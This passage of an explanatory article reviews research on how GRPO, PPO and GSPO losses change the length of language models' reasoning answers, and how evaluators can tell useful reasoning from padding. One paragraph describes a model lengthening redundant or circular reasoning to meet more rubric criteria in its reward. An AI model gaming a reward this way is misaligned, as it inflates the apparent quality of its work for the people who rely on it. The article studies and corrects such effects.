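| Constant divisor, whole answer | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When one wrong answer is four times as long as another, GRPO discourages each of its tokens only a quarter as much. It also gives each token of a right answer a larger boost when the answer is short. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this bias makes right answers shorter and wrong answers longer, and that it may account for part of the growth in answer length that people had taken for more reasoning.

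### What happened when researchers changed the loss

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with either GRPO or a corrected loss called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Answers initially grew longer as the reward rose under both methods. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without lowering accuracy.

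This is good evidence that some of the growth under GRPO did not improve accuracy. It is weaker evidence about what caused the growth, because the corrected loss also leaves out the division by the standard deviation in step 3. That division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Removing one division at a time would show how much each contributes.

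The formula for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, doesn't divide by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the code of five popular PPO programs does. The division could therefore still be the cause of the growth, even though other teams had seen the same growth with PPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that programmers copied the division from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text has the same fixed length.

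### The objection that the link is less direct

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that this explanation accounts only for the divisor. A longer answer also has more token penalties to add up, so in the example they total 1 for both lengths.

Another proposed mechanism is that GRPO lowers the probability of every token in a wrong answer, including the token that ends it, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. This happens whether or not the loss is divided by answer length, which may be why answers still grew under the corrected loss, which omits that division. The two mechanisms are compatible, and the experiment with the corrected loss suggests that the division adds to the growth.

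The paper's argument about PPO also depends on averaging over the answer's length. PPO usually penalizes the last tokens of a wrong answer most, and the penalty shrinks by 5 per cent for each token further back. For a reward of −0.5, the penalties add up to about 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 whether the answer has 100 tokens or 400, assuming that PPO's running estimate of the reward stays near zero. Averaging makes the penalty 0.1 per token for the short answer and 0.025 for the long one, but without it the length would make almost no difference.

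Fatemi and colleagues also showed that answers can get longer even when a model gets none of them right. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve in extensive sampling, so it kept receiving a reward of −0.5. As its answers grew longer, the loss fell. The model had no correct answers to learn from, so the added length can't be attributed to learned reasoning.

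GRPO training on four impossible problems shortened the answers to fewer than 80 tokens. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the group's mean, so all the advantages are zero. That left only the penalty for drifting away from the original model, and short answers probably incur less of it. Whether impossible problems make answers longer or shorter therefore depends on the algorithm.

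Extra length can still improve accuracy. A model that keeps writing will sometimes reach the right answer by chance, and training then reinforces whatever it wrote on the way. Fatemi and colleagues think this explains why accuracy can rise with length even when the loss, rather than a need for more reasoning, first made the answers longer.

### A correction that made answers longer

In February 2026, Liu, Yin and colleagues argued in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the length bias matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. The arithmetic partly supports this. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so both totals are about 3.46 in size. But Liu, Yin and colleagues did not measure the bias in GRPO separately, and balanced totals don't rule out the effect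 on wrong answers seen in the earlier experiment.

They consider the bias more serious in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a later algorithm that is more stable for some large models. GRPO calculates the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and ignores tokens whose ratio has moved too far. GSPO calculates one average ratio for the whole answer, and ignores the whole answer if that ratio has moved too far. The usual settings allow right answers to move further than wrong ones, so GSPO ignores more wrong answers. Right answers then dominate the update, and among them the division by length favours shorter ones.

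A model that reads both images and text wrote longer answers under GRPO and progressively shorter ones under GSPO, in a comparison that changed only the loss. Liu, Yin and colleagues then multiplied each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length, which cancels the division by length. They tested the corrected loss on two text models, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

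| Model | Loss | Mean tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | corrected | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | corrected | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Removing the division by length limited the growth of answers in the GRPO experiment but made them longer in this one. The direction of the effect seems to depend on whether wrong or right answers dominate the updates. An evaluator who knows only that a developer "fixed the length bias" can't predict whether the next version's answers will be longer or shorter.

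Here the longer answers came with higher accuracy, which Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute to the extra room for exploring solutions. Their results for the image model are less favourable to this view, because the length of its answers made little difference to its average score on six tests. That average rose from 39.2 per cent before training to 43.6 under GSPO, which made the answers much shorter, and to 44.0 under GRPO, which made them longer. When the researchers added harder mathematics problems to the training data, the answers no longer became much shorter under GSPO, but the average was still 43.6.

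The reward can also lengthen answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings and rewarded it for meeting criteria for good reasoning. A longer reasoning trace can meet more criteria even if some of it is redundant or circular, so they added a penalty that grows with length. They report that the length then stabilized.

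### Measuring right and wrong answers separately

Tracking the lengths of right and wrong answers separately is one way to distinguish useful reasoning from padding. Samineni and colleagues did this while training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Right answers grew slightly longer, while wrong answers first got shorter and then grew substantially longer.

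Wrong answers could have grown longer because the model, as it improves, fails mainly on the harder problems, which tend to get longer answers anyway. A second experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Samineni and colleagues trained another copy of the model only on its own right answers. That copy also solved more and more problems, but its right and wrong answers stayed about equally long.

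The copy trained only on right answers was also less accurate, solving 54 per cent of test puzzles compared with 71 per cent under GRPO. A third copy, which learned from both right and wrong answers through a simpler method, wrote longer answers than the copy trained only on right ones and solved 66 per cent. Learning from wrong answers may therefore have made this model's answers both longer and more accurate. But a model a third the size did best when trained only on right answers, solving 44 per cent compared with 38 per cent under GRPO, so learning from wrong answers doesn't improve accuracy in every model.

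In finished models, wrong answers are often far longer than right ones. Fatemi and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 averaged 3,518 tokens for right answers and 11,519 for wrong ones on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. Phi-4, which they classify as a non-reasoning model, averaged 529 tokens for right answers and 1,107 for wrong ones.

Differences in problem difficulty could produce the reported strong link between brevity and accuracy. Suppose a model always uses 1,000 tokens on easy problems and gets 90 per cent right, and always uses 5,000 on hard ones and gets 30 per cent right. With equal numbers of each, its right answers average 2,000 tokens and its wrong answers 4,500, even though length is unrelated to correctness on any given problem. The evaluator should therefore compare right and wrong answers to the same problem, using problems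 that the model solves only some of the time. The evaluator should also count answers that reach the output limit separately, because they are long and being cut off makes them wrong.

### Accuracy at a fixed token budget

Another test gives the old and new versions the same token limit. Suppose that after training, the average answer grows from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and accuracy rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The evaluator stops both versions at 2,000 tokens and asks for an immediate final answer, then repeats the test with a limit of 4,000.

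| New version at 2,000 tokens | New version at 4,000 tokens | Likely explanation |
| ---: | ---: | --- |
| 60% | 60% | The model has improved, but the extra text adds nothing |
| 50% | 60% | The improvement depends on the extra text |
| 40% | 60% | The model now spreads its work over more tokens |

The old version should also be tested with the longer limit. If it also reaches 60 per cent when it can write up to 4,000 tokens, part of the apparent improvement came from the old limit rather than from training.

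A model that reasons first and answers last would score close to zero if it were cut off without being asked for an answer, even if it had already solved the problem. But the request can disrupt a model that has never had to stop early, so a low score at a small budget doesn't prove that the model couldn't have been brief. Testing several budgets is more informative than testing one because it shows how the score changes with the budget.

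Earlier research that Fatemi and colleagues review suggests that each problem seems to need some minimum number of tokens, below which accuracy falls sharply. Very long answers bring diminishing returns and can even lower accuracy. A model whose answers grow from below the minimum to above it should therefore become more accurate, while the same growth in answers that are already long may only increase the cost.

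### Shortening the trace

A more demanding test is to make the model write less and see whether it performs worse. Fatemi and colleagues continued training two versions of R1 with PPO on eight mathematics problems that the models could solve at least some of the time. The loss favours short answers on such problems.

| Test | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Mean tokens, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 7B model | Mean tokens, 7B model |
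| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| MATH-500 | 84.2% to 81.0% | 4,842 to 1,965 | 92.9% to 90.3% | 3,718 to 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% to 30.0% | 12,104 to 6,752 | 53.3% to 51.7% | 10,510 to 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% to 69.4% | 7,847 to 2,936 | 89.4% to 88.1% | 5,674 to 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% to 53.1% | 2,597 to 821 | 50.7% to 58.1% | 1,093 to 701 |

Averaged over the four tests, answers became 54 per cent shorter for the smaller model and 40 per cent shorter for the larger one. Fatemi and colleagues say that this preserved accuracy, and average accuracy did rise slightly. But all six mathematics scores fell, by 1.2 to 3.2 points, and the averages rose only because of gains on MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice science test. They also chose which checkpoints to report by looking for short answers with reasonable accuracy, which may make the results look better than they are. Much of the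 removed text seems to have helped accuracy only a little.

The models may have improved on MMLU-STEM because they got better at finishing in the required format, rather than at reasoning, since training penalised answers without a boxed final result most heavily. Sampling settings can also change whether shortening the same model's answers appears to help or hurt. At temperature 0, the shortened 1.5B model scored 81 per cent on MATH-500, while the original scored only 70.

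Retraining changes the model as well as the text, so it can't show which parts of the original trace mattered. To test that, an evaluator can delete a passage from the trace, have the unchanged model continue from what is left, and repeat this many times. If the model reaches the right answer in 80 per cent of attempts with the passage and 78 per cent without it, the passage probably contributed little. If the success rate without the passage drops to 30 per cent, the model relied on it.

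Samineni and colleagues cite *Thought Anchors*, which found that some sentences influence the final answer far more than others. But GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces a digression in a correct answer as much as the decisive step.

Deleting one passage at a time can make useful text look like padding. If a reasoning trace checks the same calculation twice, removing either check may not change the answer, while removing both lets an error through. Evaluators should therefore also delete related passages together. Legibility, or whether people can follow the shortened trace, is a separate question.

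### What length alone can establish

If a model's answers to matched prompts get longer, its behaviour has changed, but it has not necessarily become more capable. Under PPO, answers grew longer even on problems that the model kept failing. Shorter answers do not necessarily mean a less capable model either. In another experiment by Fatemi and colleagues, models trained on small sets of competition problems became more accurate as their answers became shorter, under both PPO and GRPO.

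Longer answers give a model more tokens to reason with. This matters if its earlier answers were too short for the task, as when GPT-4 answered questions about prime numbers with only "[No]" in June 2023. Evaluators can't tell from length alone whether the model uses those tokens well, so they should also record accuracy on the same prompts. If a model already writes thousands of tokens per answer, a rise in both length and accuracy is not enough to show that the extra text helped. Showing that requires a test with a fixed token budget or with parts of the reasoning trace removed.
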